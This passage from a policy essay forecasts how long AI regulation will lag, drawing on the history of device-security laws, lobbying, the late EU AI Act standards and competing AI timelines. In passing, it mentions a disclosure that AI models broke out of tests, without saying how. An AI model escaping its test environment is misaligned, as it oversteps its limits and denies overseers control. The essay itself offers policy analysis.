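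Rivalry between states gives opponents of AI regulation an argument that device makers never had, because governments fear falling behind in AI and had no such fear about webcams. This lengthens the delay mostly in the United States. China wrote some of the earliest binding AI rules while competing hard, and governments may also race to have other countries copy their rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, some experts called for talks between the United States and China. An agreement between the two would remove part of the argument for waiting, but negotiating it would also take time.

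Device makers fought California's bills mostly through letters and testimony from trade associations. AI companies and their investors have much more money. Leading the Future, a political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch it. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

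The industry can also promise more growth. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, cite a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by about 7% over a decade. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who puts the gain for the United States at about 1% at most. Legislators who believe the larger estimate will be slower to pass laws that might reduce that growth. This delays broad laws the most, because a narrow one, such as the toy ban, threatens few companies' income.

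**Dependence on technical standards.** Hadfield and Clark observe that nearly all governments that have tried to regulate AI have relied on outside standards bodies for the detail. This is partly because it is hard to write down what a safe machine-learning model looks like. Engineers know what each part of an engine should do and can test it, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and its designers may be unable to predict it. A ban on shared passwords is easy to specify by comparison, because an inspector can check it with two units of the same camera.

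The EU's standards for high-risk AI are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request and 14 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The others are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

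Hadfield and Clark want to break this dependence with "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these competing regulators. This might produce technical methods faster than committees do. But a private regulator that relies on fees from the companies it polices has a reason to be lenient, and the government would need much of the expertise it now lacks in order to catch this. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. The proposal has itself been delayed since the two first published it in December 2019.

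### Three separate forecasts

Some of these differences should shorten the lag and others should lengthen it, so a single estimate for "AI regulation" would be misleading. A narrow rule should arrive faster than the device record suggests. A comprehensive rule faces stronger opposition than any device law did and poses a harder technical problem. Enforcement depends on regulators who have barely started.

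The ranges below are judgements, wide enough that about four in five of them should contain the true date.

| Milestone | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New narrow rule in response to the 2026 break-ins | January 2028 | January 2027 to September 2029 |
| EU high-risk duties apply to listed uses | December 2027 | December 2027 to the end of 2029 |
| General federal AI law applies in the United States | 2031 | 2028 to after 2036 |
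| First formal penalty on a major developer under an AI law, outside China | 2028 | 2027 to 2031 |
| Effective enforcement of the EU's high-risk duties | 2031 | 2029 to after 2036 |

AI already has narrow rules, so the useful question is how long legislators take to deal with a new danger. Here, a **first narrow rule** means a new binding duty, in China, the EU, Britain, the United States or an American state, that is meant to stop models from breaking out of tests. Recent narrow rules have come quickly, beginning to apply between about 11 months (the EU's ban on AI-made intimate images) and 22 months (California's chatbot law) after the events that prompted them.

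January 2028 is 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure and is when a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect. The early end of the range allows for a regulator that already has the powers it needs, as China's did in 2023. The late end is 38 months after the disclosure, which matches California's delay for devices. Regulation could take longer if developers fix the problem themselves and the public forgets it.

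**A comprehensive rule** covers AI across many uses and companies. South Korea's applied after 38 months, though the government has suspended fines for at least a year. The EU's has perhaps a one-in-three chance of another postponement, because the standards are late again and legislators have shown that they can move the deadline in seven months. But they already knew the standards were missing when they chose December 2027, which makes another delay less likely.

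The United States is much harder to forecast. Members of the new Congress want AI rules, according to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, but a bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this constraint as a way to get modest legislation. Strict legislation would probably have to wait until the presidential term ends in January 2029. If Congress then took a year or two to pass a law and gave companies another year to comply, the law would apply in about 2031.

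An earlier date would most likely come from a deal that imposes light federal duties and overrides state laws. The House draft of June 2026 proposed such a deal, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a law would count as a comprehensive rule in the table, but it could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. The range has no upper limit because Congress has still not passed a general device law, ten years after the Dyn attack.

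Britain might introduce a bill on the most powerful AI models after the G20 summit of November 2027. If the bill were introduced then and took as long as the PSTI Act, 29 months from introduction to application, its duties would begin in April 2030. The first table gives a date within a month of this by adding Britain's device delay to ChatGPT's release date, but the match is a coincidence.

**Effective enforcement** means that an authority regularly tests the covered systems, publishes its findings and acts on breaches, and that most companies comply. A first fine alone would not meet this standard, and it could come much sooner. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, but the British device regulator does not seem to have used its formal powers in the first 23 months.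 The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models only since August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply, so 2028 is a reasonable middle estimate.

Routine enforcement of the high-risk duties will take longer because most systems already on the market will be exempt at first. National regulators also have to hire people who can examine AI systems, and they are competing with companies that pay more. After the device laws, many makers did only the minimum that outsiders could check on a website. Companies may treat AI documentation the same way. If they do, a regulator that measures compliance by counting documents will report success too early.

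Another reason for wide ranges is that dates for legislation are among the things AI forecasters get wrong. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the accuracy of AI forecasts on different subjects, using the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical claims, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, largely came true, while most of those about politics and culture did not.

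### How fast AI itself may move

A five-year delay in regulation does little harm if the technology hardly changes in that time. Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades, so they imply very different amounts of harm from the same delay.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has one of the shortest timelines, with AI taking over most of the work of AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland broadly agreed that the story's overall shape is meant to be reasonable but that many of its details are unlikely. He said it is debatable whether its dates describe the median or only the most likely single outcome.

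Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a somewhat later date. According to a summary of her interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, she expects systems in the early 2030s that beat the best human experts at any task done on a computer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate AI that could keep itself going without people, running its own factories and power supply. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

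Among the longer forecasts, the researcher Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI would need about 30 years to do everything a remote worker can do. Erdil has since moved his dates earlier. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

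The recent record favours the shorter forecasts, though less clearly than it first appears. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. Researchers came closer but still underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd says he underestimated it too.

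Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more favourable to forecasters. In its survey, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters most underestimated hacking, the ability used in the break-ins of 2026. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, models scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecast. The survey does not contradict Todd, because it covered only one year and individual benchmarks.

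If *AI 2027* is roughly right and rules arrive on the forecast dates, the EU's high-risk duties will start too late to shape the change, and no general American law will exist. Comprehensive legislation would come too late to make a difference, however fast it moved from here. The only useful rules would be those in force by 2027, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the Californian and New York frontier laws, and any narrow rules legislators could add in a few months.

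If Cotra is right about the early 2030s, the central estimates for both an American law and effective European enforcement fall in the same few years as the change she expects. Delay to a comprehensive law would matter most in that case, because one or two years could decide whether a working regulator exists before the most capable systems do. Cotra wants early warning systems and transparency duties for AI companies, which are the kind of narrow rules that legislators have recently passed quickly.

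Erdil's median date for full automation leaves much more time. A government that started in July 2026 and moved as slowly as the EU did on devices would finish in September 2037, about three years before that date. Its citizens would still suffer ordinary harms in the meantime, from biased hiring software to chatbots that encourage suicide, so rules against them are just as urgent under a long forecast.

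### Delay as learning, and delay as lost opportunity

Some delay produces better rules. Kulothungan and colleagues give two examples. In 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, biologists who had paused some genetic engineering experiments agreed on safety procedures. Laboratories around the world adopted them, so formal regulation later required few changes. In the 1990s, the US government let companies and technical bodies lead on the internet. A 1996 law protected websites from liability for what their users posted, and the industry grew very quickly.

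Kulothungan and colleagues admit that the internet example also had drawbacks, including fraud, weak security and dominance by a few companies. Insecure devices were another result of the same approach. Asilomar is a better example of learning, but it involved a fairly small scientific community that paused its work while it considered what to do, whereas AI developers have kept selling their products while governments consider the rules.

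Percy and colleagues are right that early regulation can do damage and that nobody may ever know for certain whether a particular rule came too early. They mention rules said to have held back the first cars, and pollution rules said to have protected large firms that could afford to comply. They also give an example of regulating too late, the radioactive drinks that companies sold before regulators stepped in.

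The argument that regulators missed their chance is simplest for devices. ESET's *Should we regulate AI?*, a post by Tony Anscombe, argues that governments should have set standards for connected devices in about 2010, when fewer than a billion existed. By 2023 there were close to 20 billion, and no standard could apply to those already sold. ESET sells software that protects against poor device security, but the argument does not depend on its interests. Anscombe concedes that voters in 2008 would have thought it a waste of money to regulate products they had never heard of.

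Anscombe draws the same lesson for AI, that governments should have discussed ethics when companies began developing it. The lesson applies only in part, because developers can change a hosted model years after its release, so a late rule can still improve it. But a late rule cannot retrieve a model that people have downloaded. By then, companies, schools and government offices will also have come to depend on AI as it is, and faster software updates do not solve this dependence, which is Collingridge's second problem.

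Waiting to regulate is useful only if somebody uses the time. The British government did so in 2019, when responses to its consultation persuaded it to drop a weak labelling scheme. But governments had the results of the Carna census from March 2013 and did very little with them before Mirai. The EU could use its 16-month postponement well or waste it. Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that legislators delayed the rules and made mostly cosmetic changes. People who want stricter rules could make nearly the same complaint, since companies will spend those 16 months selling systems that the exemption for older products may then protect.
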